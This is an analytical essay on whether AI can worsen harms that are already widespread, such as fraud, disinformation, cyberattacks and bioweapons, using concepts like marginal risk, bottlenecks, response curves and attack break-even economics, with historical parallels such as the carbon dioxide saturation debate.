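# When is it true that AI cannot make an already bad problem worse?

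## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

The saturation claim is that a harm is already so widespread that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot noticeably add to it. People usually make this claim in reply to a warning. If someone warns that AI will flood an election with falsehoods or teach a terrorist to make a virus, for example, they answer that the falsehoods or the instructions are already everywhere. Economists, AI companies and academic researchers have all made versions of this claim about harms that otherwise have little in common.

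The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in a Bloomberg column that AI-generated misinformation would not be a major problem in the 2024 US election campaign. His reason, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Demand for Political Misinformation is a Bigger Problem than the Supply*, was that "so many other forms of misinformation are already so rife". Cowen argued that many supporters of Donald Trump wanted to believe that the 2020 election had been stolen, and believed it without needing a fake video.

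The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports the claim about weapons. Biosecurity experts had shared transcripts in which chatbots described how to buy genetic material and turn it into a weapon. Sceptics replied that chatbots present information already available on the internet. In another case, police accused a physician in India of trying to extract ricin, a lethal toxin, and the physician had asked ChatGPT for advice. A spokesperson for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise said that, going by public reports, the doctor had looked for information already accessible online.

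There is a similar claim about fraud. A person Fortune (2023) interviewed after the release of ChatGPT said, "You can send silly, stupid emails and make millions of dollars," and asked why a criminal would go to the trouble of training AI models for the job. The idea is older than the current technology in the case of surveillance. The Tynan Files quotes Scott McNealy, who was head of the computer company Sun Microsystems, as saying in 1999, "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it."

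All of these speakers point to how bad things are, and all but McNealy, who was not talking about AI, conclude that AI will change little. But how bad a problem is now doesn't establish how much worse it can get. A country that loses ten billion dollars to fraud this year may lose ten billion next year, or fifteen. The conclusion needs another premise, and people who make the saturation claim rely on quite different ones, often without saying which they mean.

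### Measuring a change

The baseline is the situation without the AI system. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the system minus the expected harm at the baseline. If a town would see 1,000 thefts a month without an AI tool and 1,030 with it, the marginal risk is 30 thefts a month, regardless of whether 1,000 is a lot or a little. Marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline, and companies and governments do not all use the same one in their rules.

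Uplift is the measured gain in what people can do with AI over what they can do with other tools, usually the internet. OpenAI ran an early uplift test for biological weapons, comparing GPT-4, a 2023 model, with web search as an aid to creating a dangerous virus or bacterium. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reports that the model was barely more helpful than the web. Uplift is only one part of marginal risk, because a person who gains a skill may not want to use it, or may lack something else the attack requires. Measurements of uplift also go out of date. According to slides from the California State Assembly, the objection that measured uplift was small was "(arguably)" true in early 2024, but better models and web access had since led OpenAI to classify the biological risk as "moderate".

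When a harm requires several steps, the slowest step is the bottleneck, and it limits how much harm gets done even if the other steps improve. If a gang can deceive 100 people a month but launder the money of only 20, it will rob 20, and getting better at deceiving people won't increase that number.

### Four statements that pass for one

We can use these terms to distinguish four statements that people often run together. The first is that the harm has reached a ceiling, a level above which more attempts, content or tools add almost nothing. The second is that AI improves a step that was never the bottleneck. The third is that other tools or people would supply the same thing anyway. The fourth is that AI does add something, but other causes deserve attention first.

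An invented case shows that any one of these can be true while the rest are false. A gang robs the residents of a town by email. Each theft requires a convincing message and a "money mule", someone who lets the stolen money pass through their own bank account. Only one hundred residents would ever fall for such a message.

| The one true statement | How things stand in the town | Thefts a month without AI | Thefts a month with AI |
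| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harm is at its ceiling | Messages used to be the limit, but the gang now reaches and robs all 100 every month. No other tool could write the extra messages AI writes. | 100 | 100 |
| AI improves a step that was never the bottleneck | The gang has always had messages to spare and mules for only 20 thefts. No other tool writes as many messages as AI. | 20 | 20 |
| Something else would supply the same | Mules are plentiful. AI would double the thefts from 20 to 40, but so would a kit of ready-made messages on sale at the same price. | 40 (with the kit) | 40 |
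| AI adds something, but another cause matters more | Mules are plentiful and there is no kit. AI adds 5 thefts. A delay on large bank transfers would prevent 15. | 20 | 25 |

The marginal risk is zero in three of the four rows, but for different reasons, some of which last longer than others. If the gang in the second row recruits more mules, AI's extra messages immediately begin to matter. If the police shut down the seller of the kit in the third row, AI begins to account for 20 thefts a month. Only in the first row can the gang improve every step without stealing any more.

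So the statements need different evidence. A claim of a ceiling needs evidence that the response curve, which relates the amount of a cause (messages, attackers, exposures) to the amount of harm, is flat from the present point upwards. Comparing places or periods with very different volumes of scam email would help to test this, but a count of existing scam emails, the evidence people most often offer, would not. Ceilings and bottlenecks are easy to confuse because both look like a harm that has stopped growing. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of AI in the cybercrime underground, draws on an earlier model of how criminal uses of technology grow. That model separates bottlenecks, which inhibit scaling, from saturation mechanisms, such as competition over resources, which put hard limits on growth.

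To show that AI improves the wrong step, one has to follow an attack from start to finish and find where attempts fail. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* explicitly argues that the bottleneck for disinformation has always been distributing it, while generative AI helps with generating it. For fraud, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorted discussion on an underground forum by stage of the crime. It found only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000 in the two late stages, which it labels Execution and Extraction. That fits the idea that AI is helping with the earlier stages. It would support the claim that AI misses the bottleneck only if there were also evidence that the late stages are what hold fraudsters back, and forum discussion is an indirect measure of what fraudsters do.

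The bottleneck can also differ between attackers. Sceptics in the New York Times article said that making a deadly virus takes years of hands-on expertise, which a chatbot can't provide. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said in the same article that experienced actors often have less trouble making the virus than turning it into a weapon, and that the chats with logistical detail could help skilled biologists refine a plan. In surveillance, the argument may even support the opposite conclusion. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) argues that data collection had long outpaced anyone's ability to interpret the data, and that AI can now do the analysis. If so, AI has improved the step that was the bottleneck, and it hardly matters how much data was already there.

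To test the claim that something else would do the same job as AI, we have to compare the two. Uplift tests are one such comparison. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* makes another. It examines every case that the WIRED AI Elections Project collected from the 2024 elections and estimates what similar content would have cost without AI. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones were cheap to replicate by other means. This is decent evidence about the collected cases, but it doesn't show whether an even lower price draws in people who otherwise wouldn't have bothered.

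"It was already online" is a weaker argument than it sounds, because the online source has to be available to the same person, take similar time and skill to use, and provide the same thing. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test its chatbot, told the New York Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A search engine is a poor substitute for that. In the ricin case, OpenAI's reply shows at most that the doctor could have found the information elsewhere, not that he would have.

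Anyone who makes the remaining statement, about priorities, concedes that the marginal risk is above zero. AI as Normal Technology argues that the focus on disinformation draws attention away from urgent problems such as nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and the Knight First Amendment Institute piece recommends looking at the demand for misinformation before the supply. Either could be right, and one could check by comparing the sizes of the harms and the costs of reducing them. But neither is a reason to think that AI cannot make disinformation worse. People often defend the modest statement about priorities and then talk as if they had established that AI cannot make the problem worse.

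Some authors also make several of these claims at once, about different parts of a problem. Hughes and colleagues find that economic saturation is helping to prevent new forms of AI-related harm from scaling, and that low-skilled offenders gain little from AI coding tools compared with the pre-made scripts they already have. They also find that AI has had its main impact in areas criminals had already heavily automated, such as social media bots and some romance scams. Their finding about saturation does not apply to cybercrime in general.

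### Hirschman's futility thesis

Arguments of this kind are much older than AI, and the economist Albert Hirschman named one group of them the futility thesis. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, Hirschman (1988) sorted the arguments made against the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state into three theses. The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger some earlier achievement. The futility thesis is that it will achieve nothing, because it touches only the surface and leaves the "deep" structures of society as they were. Hirschman expanded this work into a 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, where he wrote that on this view attempts at change simply fail to "make a dent" (reprinted in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*).

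The critics of reform whom Hirschman described denied that a remedy would make things better, whereas the saturation claim denies that a technology will make things worse. The reasoning is otherwise similar, since both hold that a large, visible change will leave the underlying problem as it was. The two become the same argument when the subject is a safeguard. If the recipe is already online, then training a chatbot to refuse to give it achieves nothing, which is a futility thesis in the strict sense. Sceptics in the weapons debate add that restrictions could delay drug discovery. That is an argument about the harm restrictions do, and it needs its own evidence because it could be true even if the safeguards worked perfectly.

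The political theorist John Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, observed that futility arguments are persuasive because it is easy to believe that nothing will change. He also noted that telling people an action will have no important consequences gives them a much weaker reason against it than telling them the consequences will be nasty. Similarly, a true saturation claim about AI removes one objection to releasing a system but gives no reason to release it.

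None of this shows that the saturation claim is false. Hirschman added in a footnote that futility arguments are not exclusive to reactionaries, since people out of power commonly use them against whatever those in power are doing. Dunn thought all three theses are easy to misapply but are sometimes extremely urgent warnings. Hirschman's work is a reason to ask for evidence, because people readily accept such arguments without it.

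### Glover on making no difference

Philosophy is more helpful for working out when such an argument is sound. Glover (1975), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (the Polish translation of "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It"), considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover distinguishes this from the "drop in the ocean" argument that one's contribution is too small to matter.

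Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, describes what Glover called a size illusion, in which people move from "my gift won't make a significant difference to the famine", which is true, to "my gift won't make a significant difference to anyone", which is often false. The word "noticeably" in the saturation claim makes the same mistake easy. Suppose a million people a year fall for scams and AI adds 500. No national statistic would show a rise of 0.05 per cent, but 500 more people would have lost their money.

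Other contributions really do have only a tiny effect on each person. Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold. A candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that doesn't carry the total across that line doesn't change who wins. Running an electric heater during a power shortage involves what Glover calls a discrimination threshold. The heater might leave the whole community without power for an extra hundredth of a second, which nobody could perceive, but the loss is real and grows with every additional heater. Glover argues for a principle of divisibility, under which an act below this threshold counts as a fraction of the perceptible harm, not as zero. If a hundred such acts together make a perceptible difference, each is responsible for a hundredth of it.

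The argument for it is a story in which 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so on their next raid each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Every bowl holds 100 beans, and nobody can tell the difference that a single bean makes. Each bandit leaves with 100 beans, a full meal, and can say that he has harmed no villager perceptibly. The villagers still lose all 10,000 beans. Anyone who counts each imperceptible theft as zero harm has to conclude that the second raid did no harm.

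So the saturation claim about AI can't be established just by showing that each fake article, scam message or new model adds an imperceptible amount of harm, because imperceptible amounts can add up to a large one. Glover accepts the argument from a negligible difference where the small amounts never add up to a perceptible harm. A harm at its ceiling meets that condition, because if neither the hundredth extra message nor the millionth has any effect, the extra messages add no harm in total.

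The scientist's excuse, that somebody else would do it, is harder to answer. Glover doesn't think it works to reply by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he notes that one must describe the act fully, so the question becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Nothing would change, just as nothing changes when a single scientist does so. Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses on principle may shift colleagues' opinions a little and is free to do something useful instead, so the overall outcomes may differ even if somebody else takes the job.

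Kagan (2011) describes a related difficulty in general form, in which the results are bad if enough people do a certain thing, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. Five AI developers could be in that position. Each may truthfully say that the other four would supply the same capability, so its own marginal risk is zero. Yet the five together may have made the world more dangerous than it would be if none had supplied it. Both calculations are correct because they use different baselines.

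Glover also describes spirals, a kind of side effect he thought people underrate, in which the number of people acting in some way influences how many do so next. In a run on a currency, a fall in the number of buyers lowers confidence, which drives away more buyers. A small addition can then have a disproportionately large effect. He admits that one often cannot say even roughly where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go.

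## What gives a harm a ceiling?

We can write the harm that attackers do in a year as a product of four numbers:

harm = attempts × share that reach a target × share that succeed × damage per success

Suppose a gang sends a million scam emails. Filters stop 90 per cent of them, so 100,000 arrive. One recipient in a thousand pays $500, so the 100 victims lose $50,000 in total.

Now suppose the mail providers never let through more than 100,000 of the gang's emails, however many it sends. If AI only writes more emails, the loss stays at $50,000. If AI also makes them convincing enough that two recipients in a thousand pay, the loss doubles to $100,000, even though no more emails arrive. A ceiling on one factor therefore limits the total harm only if AI doesn't increase the other factors. Because the factors multiply, a 20 per cent rise in each of the four slightly more than doubles the harm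 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07).

Two of the factors are shares, so they cannot exceed 100 per cent. The success rate of an attack that already works half the time can at most double, while that of an attack that works once in a thousand attempts could rise a thousandfold. The fact that people ignore nearly all the scams they receive is therefore not evidence that the harm is near its maximum.

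*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a similar product to estimate the harm from nine kinds of cyberattack, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage. It compared a baseline of little or no AI use with attackers who had the best AI of late 2025. Estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios, and the largest contributor was never attempts per attacker, the factor closest to what people mean by "there is already so much of it". Phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) had the largest proportional rise, although it is already extremely common.

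These estimates are weak evidence of the effect's real size. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, and language models playing experts estimated the rest. In the scenario that both estimated, the human experts' estimates of the increase were much larger than the models', and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. But the exercise does show that we can conclude little from a high number of attempts alone.

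### Response curves that flatten

A simple response curve with a ceiling is

H = Hmax · x / (x + K)

where H is the harm, x is the amount of the cause (scam messages, say), Hmax is the ceiling, and K is the amount of the cause that produces half of the maximum harm. What happens when the cause doubles depends on where it starts.

| Amount of the cause | Harm as a share of the ceiling | Share after the cause doubles | Rise in harm |
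| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1K | 9.1% | 16.7% | 83% |
| K | 50% | 66.7% | 33% |
| 9K | 90% | 94.7% | 5% |

A count of existing scam messages can't establish a ceiling, because losses at a billion messages a day could be far below the ceiling or close to it. Even if they are close, the remaining rise may matter, since a further 5 per cent on a $10 billion loss is $500 million.

K and Hmax are also specific to one kind of attack on one population. If AI produces scams that fool people who saw through the old ones, Hmax goes up. Doubling Hmax doubles the harm at every point on the curve, including the nearly flat part.

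Psychologists have measured one such curve for the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed 57 people trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times and a week later asked them to rate how true the statements were from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, and those seen 1, 9, 18 and 27 times averaged 4.26, 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87. The first exposure added 0.62 points, the next eight together added 0.52, and the last eighteen added 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

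Hassan and Barber describe the relation as logarithmic, so each doubling of the exposures adds about the same amount. A logarithm has no ceiling, but they expect the gains to become too small to matter in practice. The averages in this experiment flatten faster than a logarithm would, though 57 people are too few to establish the exact shape of the curve. The effect was also unusually large. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by a little over a third of a standard deviation.

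This supports a narrow version of the saturation claim. A machine that shows somebody the same falsehood for the 27th time adds almost nothing to that person's belief. But x counts one person's exposures to one statement. Someone who has never seen the falsehood starts at zero, where the curve is steepest, and so does someone who has seen it 27 times but now sees a different one. Every individual curve in a country can flatten while the country's overall curve stays steep, if the extra messages reach new people or make new claims.

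### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the job allows. If a step takes a share s of the effort and becomes k times faster, total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, 20 of which go on writing messages. If AI makes the writing instant, the attack takes 80 hours, and a gang can complete five attacks in the 400 hours that four used to take. Its output is then 1.25 times what it was, and no further improvement in writing can raise it. If writing took 90 of the 100 hours, making it instant would leave 10 hours per attack and give 10 times the output.

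In the town with the money mules, better messages added nothing, although Amdahl's law would have allowed some gain. The law assumes that people can move the hours they save to the remaining steps. A gang member who no longer has to write emails may be able to research victims instead, but he can't turn the time he saves into more bank accounts.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google what it would take, without AI, to repeat thirteen major cyberattacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak and Equifax data breach. The experts estimated that building the malicious tool took about 36 per cent of the resources on average, and gathering information about the target about 19 per cent. By Amdahl's law, if AI eliminated the resources needed to build the tool, attackers could carry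 out about 1.6 times as many attacks with the same total resources. Eliminating those needed to gather information would give about 1.24 times as many, and eliminating both about 2.2 times. These figures are rough because they use average shares and most of the attacks were one-off operations that nobody would run in series.

The example also shows how a bottleneck moves. Once tool-building takes no work, information-gathering makes up 30 per cent of the work that remains. Eliminating that work too multiplies output by 1.43, compared with 1.24 when tool-building still takes work.

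Amdahl's law applies only to attackers who can already carry out every step. Someone who can't build the tool completes no attacks, so if AI enables their first one, a speed-up factor can't measure the change. Rodriguez and colleagues consider enabling such people the more serious danger, and argue that AI's main risk in this area is sharply reducing the resources needed for stages that have kept complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

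It also assumes that the job stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to people working with AI agents, cites computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 reply that people with more computing power take on bigger problems. Attackers could do the same. Suppose a gang spends 80 hours building a fake bank website and 20 hours writing 1,000 messages that lead to it. If writing becomes ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives 1.22 times as many campaigns. But the gang could instead spend the same 20 hours writing 10,000 messages for one website. If thefts rise in proportion to messages, it steals ten times as much. So it matters whether the attacker has to repeat the slow step for every victim or do it only once.

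Speeding up one step can also get in the way of a slower one. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes this in chip design, where AI agents can propose more variants than engineers and testing tools can inspect, so the number of proposals rises while fewer changes are accepted. A gang that answers every reply by hand could have the same problem if it received ten times as many, at least until it automated the answering too.

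### Finite pools

Finally, a harm can have a ceiling because victims, attention and money can run out. Suppose 1,000 people in a city would fall for a certain scam, each of them only once, and every campaign catches a random half of those left. The first campaign catches 500 people, the second 250, the third 125 and the tenth only one. After that, cheaper or more frequent campaigns can't do noticeable damage.

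In *Part II* of an essay on carbon dioxide, the climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert (blogging as raypierre, 2007) describes children beside a conveyor belt of red, green and blue sweets, all of whom eat only the red ones. Once two children are eating every red sweet, a third makes no difference unless that child likes green ones. Similarly, the thousand potential victims are only the people vulnerable to this particular scam, and a version in another language, or one that imitates a relative's voice, may reach a different thousand. Cheaper attacks also enlarge the pool, because they make it worthwhile to target people with less to steal. The pool also refills as victims earn new savings and other people reach the age or circumstances in which the scam works on them.

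Attention seems the most obviously finite of the three, since nobody can read for more than 24 hours a day. But that caps how many falsehoods people read only if they already read nothing else. If 2 per cent of what someone reads is false, that share can double without any change in the time spent reading. Finite savings likewise cap fraud only when thieves have already taken most of what they could reach.

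### The carbon dioxide argument

Climate science had its own saturation claim, which most of the field accepted for about fifty years. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that changes in the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would alter the Earth's temperature. The gas lets sunlight in but absorbs infrared radiation, which is how the planet loses heat. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) recounts how Knut Ångström, another Swede, had an assistant named Koch shine infrared through a tube of carbon dioxide and then cut the amount of gas by a third. Koch reported that the absorption changed by no more than 0.4 per cent. Ångström concluded that the gas already absorbed nearly all the infrared it could, so adding more would have a negligible effect.

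Researchers also believed that water vapour blocked the same wavelengths. A US Weather Bureau publication called this a "fatal blow" to the carbon dioxide theory, and in 1951 a standard handbook of meteorology still treated the question as settled. The physicist E. O. Hulburt in 1931 and the engineer Guy Callendar in 1938 were among the few who disagreed, but they persuaded few others. Better measurements and digital computers changed that. Lewis Kaplan showed in 1952 that more carbon dioxide in the upper atmosphere must alter the balance of radiation, and in 1956 Gilbert Plass calculated that doubling the gas would warm the surface by 3 to 4°C. People outside the field were still making the old argument when Weart and Pierrehumbert (2007) answered it in *A Saturated Gassy Argument*.

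Ångström was right about part of the spectrum. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared most strongly at wavelengths near 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and more weakly on either side. At the pre-industrial concentration, according to raypierre, the atmosphere was saturated only between about 13.5 and 17 microns. Extra gas does almost nothing there. But just outside that range, some radiation was still getting through, and extra gas blocks more of it, which widens the saturated band.

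It widens by the same amount each time the concentration of the gas doubles. If the strength of absorption halves with each step away from the centre, doubling the gas makes the air as opaque one step beyond the old edge as it was at the old edge, so the edge moves out by one step. *A Net Flux-Weighted Analytical Generalization of the Greenhouse Effect* (2026) expresses absorption at a distance d from the centre as C·k·e^(−αd), where C is the concentration and k and α are constants. The edge is where this falls to some fixed level T, so d = ln(C·k/T)/α. Doubling C adds (ln 2)/α to d, whatever C was before.

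The extra heat trapped by carbon dioxide therefore grows logarithmically with its concentration. *Why the Forcing from Carbon Dioxide Scales as the Logarithm* (Romps, Seeley and Edman, 2022) puts the increase at about 4 watts per square metre for each doubling, and finds that the pattern holds from 4 to 4,096 parts per million. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million adds about 4 watts, but another 280 parts adds only about 2.3. If the response were proportional, the second 280 would add as much as the first, and if Ångström had been right, both would add roughly nothing. Partial saturation greatly reduces the warming, and raypierre estimates that if the gas absorbed all wavelengths equally, a doubling would warm the Earth by about 50°C instead of 2 to 4°C.

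Ångström's argument was also flawed because the tube was a poor model of the atmosphere. The Earth loses heat to space from thin, cold layers high up, and Koch's measurements did not represent absorption there. Extra gas raises the height from which radiation escapes to where the air is colder and radiates less. As AIP explains, this would matter even if the lower atmosphere absorbed all the infrared that reached it.

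The experiment also covered too small a range. The true change in Koch's tube was about 1 per cent. Koch missed it, and Ångström would have dismissed it as insignificant anyway. raypierre thinks that comparing a 10-centimetre tube with a 1-metre one would probably have revealed the correct law, even with the instruments of the time. People who test saturation claims about AI can make the same mistake. If the number of scam messages rises by a third in a year and losses barely move, losses may have levelled off, or they may be growing logarithmically with the number of messages, too slowly for one year's change to show it. Comparing losses across a tenfold difference in the number of messages would be far more informative.

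Harms from AI need not follow a logarithm too. Physicists have measured how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs at thousands of wavelengths, and nobody has comparable measurements for fraud or propaganda. But it is easy to repeat the mistake of looking only at the centre of the absorption band. Someone who observes that regular internet users have seen every kind of scam is describing the people who are already most exposed, and any extra harm will be among people who have been less exposed.

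### Five conditions

The claim that AI can't noticeably add to a harm because the harm is already at its limit holds only if all five conditions below are met. If any one fails, AI could add some harm, though the amount may be small. The separate argument that other tools would do the same job as AI doesn't rely on these conditions in the same way, because it depends on the baseline chosen for comparison.

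1. **AI does not touch the bottleneck.** If it does, output rises until some other step becomes the limit. Where attackers are running out of victims, the supply of victims is the bottleneck, and AI touches it whenever it makes more people worth attacking or easier to deceive.

2. **AI does not change the quality or kind of attack.** A more convincing attack raises the share that succeed, and a more ambitious one raises the damage per success. A new kind of attack may reach a pool that nobody has drawn on yet.

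3. **New attackers displace old ones.** If fifty gangs already rob everyone who can be robbed, another fifty only divide the same takings. If there are victims to spare, or if the newcomers want something other than money, their attacks come on top of the existing ones.

4. **Defences are not pushed into overload.** A curve measured at today's volume reflects filters, moderators and police who can cope with today's volume. If they fall behind, a larger share of attacks gets through and the curve can turn upwards again.

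5. **Harm does not compound.** The product at the start of this section counts each success once. If a thief uses one stolen account to rob the owner's friends, and then uses their accounts in turn, a small increase in first thefts can lead to a much larger increase in the total.

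## What happens when an attack gets cheaper but no better?

Criminals leave many people alone because attacking them would cost more than it would bring in. When AI makes an attack cheaper, some of those people become worth attacking, even if the attack is no better than before. People who doubt that AI adds to a harm often accept that it makes attacks cheaper, but argue that nothing important has changed because criminals already used the same attacks. That would follow if criminals were already attacking everyone they could.

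### The break-even value

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success brings in v. The attacker expects to take p × v per attempt, so the attempt pays if p × v > c, or equivalently if

v > c / p

The right-hand side is the break-even value, the lowest target value that covers the cost of the attack. If an attempt costs $100 and works 1 per cent of the time, the attacker spends an average of $10,000 per success, so only targets worth more than $10,000 are profitable to attack.

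If the cost of an attack falls to a tenth, so does the break-even value. The number of additional people this exposes depends on how value is distributed among them. Wealth roughly follows a Pareto distribution at the top, in which a few people have a great deal and most have little. Under this distribution, the share of targets worth more than v is (m/v)^α, where m is the minimum value and α determines how quickly that share falls as v rises.

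In this example, the values of a million targets follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100 and an exponent (α) of 1.2. Half of the targets are worth less than $178, but a few rich ones raise the average to $600. If each attempt costs $100 and 1 per cent succeed, only targets worth more than $10,000 are worth attacking. Their share is (100/10,000)^1.2, or about 0.4 per cent, which is about 4,000 people. One attempt on each produces about 40 victims. The average value of targets above a threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, or six times here, so the victims lose an average of $60,000 each. The same calculation at lower costs gives the other rows.

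| Cost per attempt | Break-even value | Targets worth attacking | Victims | Average loss | Total losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $10,000 | about 4,000 | 40 | $60,000 | $2.4 million |
| $10 | $1,000 | about 63,000 | 631 | $6,000 | $3.8 million |
| $1 | $100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $600 | $6.0 million |

The attack in the last row is no more convincing than the attack in the first, but it is a hundred times cheaper. That multiplies the number of victims by 250 and the money lost by 2.5. Losses grow much less than the number of victims because the people who become worth attacking have less to steal. The 591 victims added in the second row lose about $2,400 each, and the 9,369 added in the third lose about $240 each.

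So whether AI has made this problem much worse depends on which harm we count. A bank adding up stolen dollars would see losses rise by 150 per cent, which is large but small compared with a hundredfold fall in cost. A police force that had to interview every victim would do 250 times as many interviews. Counting dollars also treats taking $240 from someone who has little else as 250 times less harmful than taking $60,000 from someone rich, which many people would reject.

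Below $1 per attempt, the harm stops growing because every target is already worth attacking. At 10 cents there are still 10,000 victims and $6 million in losses, and only the attacker's profit grows, from $5 million to $5.9 million. The saturation claim is correct here, but it assumes that nobody is worth less than $100 and that the attacker tries each person only once. Ten attempts at 10 cents cost the same as one at $1. They produce about 95,600 victims if each has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, but still only 10,000 if the same 1 per cent of people fall for the attack every time.

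### Changing the assumptions

Losses rose only 2.5-fold because a few people held so much of the value, and the attacker was already targeting them at $100. Until everyone is worth attacking, cutting the cost by a factor of k multiplies victims by k^α and losses by k^(α−1). With α = 2, which spreads value more evenly, the same hundredfold fall in cost raises losses a hundredfold, from $20,000 to $2 million, and the number of victims from 1 to 10,000. Anyone who argues that cheaper attacks add little to losses therefore needs evidence that the valuable targets were already under attack and hold most of the value.

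The example also assumes that the attacker can see what each target is worth. If he can't, he has to judge by the average, which makes each attempt worth $6 to him (1 per cent of $600). He attacks nobody at $100 or $10 per attempt, and everybody at $1. Losses therefore stay at zero while the cost falls by 90 per cent, then jump to $6 million once it drops below $6. The fact that earlier price cuts did no harm doesn't show that the next one will be harmless.

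An attack that succeeds more often would still do more harm than one that is only cheaper. Raising the success chance from 1 to 10 per cent at a cost of $100 lowers the break-even value to $1,000, just as cutting the cost to $10 does, and exposes the same 63,000 people. But ten times as many attempts succeed, so there are 6,310 victims and $38 million in losses, compared with 631 and $3.8 million. Sceptics who say that AI has made attacks no better are therefore making a relevant point, but harm can still rise when attacks only get cheaper.

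### Why most people escaped targeted attacks

In the 2010s Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this kind of reasoning to explain a puzzle about internet security. In *When Does Targeting Make Sense for an Attacker?*, Herley (2013) asked why not everyone was hacked every day, when most users neglected basic precautions and so many kinds of attack were possible.

*Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, another Herley paper, argues that many technically possible attacks are economically infeasible for criminals who want money from two billion internet users, because those criminals have costs and must expect to make a profit. The usual model of security instead assumes one defender facing one determined attacker who will try everything, so a single weakness is enough to lose. The paper argues that this model suits high-security settings but not these criminals.

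Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take some effort for each person. Mass email is scalable because, once the equipment is in place, sending ten million deceptive emails costs hardly more than sending five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explained when Herley presented the paper. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so each has to be worth more than average. Targeting therefore works only if value is very concentrated and the attacker can see who has it.

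Suppose that tailoring an attack to one person takes an hour of work worth $20 and succeeds 1 per cent of the time. To break even, the attacker must get at least $2,000 from each success, and in the example above fewer than 3 per cent of people are worth that much. The rest still get the mass emails, but they are safe from the tailored attack even if they take no precautions.

AI can do much of that hour's work. If it cuts the cost to 5 cents without changing the success rate, the break-even value falls to $5 and everyone in the example is worth a tailored attack. Only rich people faced attacks this good before, so even if tailored attacks get cheaper but no better, most people can end up facing better attacks than they used to.

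### Tailored attacks on a large scale

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, applied this idea to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They argued that attackers had been able to put great effort into one valuable target or attack millions of people in the same way, but almost never both, and that language models could let them do both.

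Their simple model gives the value of an attack as

profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

The last term explains why criminals mostly left obscure software alone. A program with 10,000 users is usually cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, because fewer people work to protect it, but not a thousand times cheaper. Suppose an attack takes $1 from every user, and preparing it costs $1 million for the popular program and $20,000 for the obscure one. Attacking the popular program earns $9 million, while attacking the obscure one loses $10,000. If AI cuts the cost of attacking the obscure program to $2,000, the attack earns $8,000, which is a small sum, but there are a great many obscure programs to attack.

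Cheap tailoring also affects the first term. A criminal who has broken into a million computers can't afford to pay someone to work out what each owner would pay most to protect, so he makes the same demand of everyone. Carlini and colleagues measured the cost of this kind of search on a public archive of half a million emails from the energy company Enron. Searching it for sensitive details cost about $1.50 with conventional software and $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable language models, but one of those models found about twice as many passwords, with fewer false alarms. By their estimate, the extra expense pays off if a password is worth more than 40 cents. This is another break-even value, and it falls as models get cheaper. One small model was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

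Carlini and colleagues argue that a language model's mistakes matter much less to a criminal than to, say, a hospital. If 10 per cent of attempts fail because the model has reported a flaw that isn't there, the attacker loses about 10 per cent of the value and carries on with the rest.

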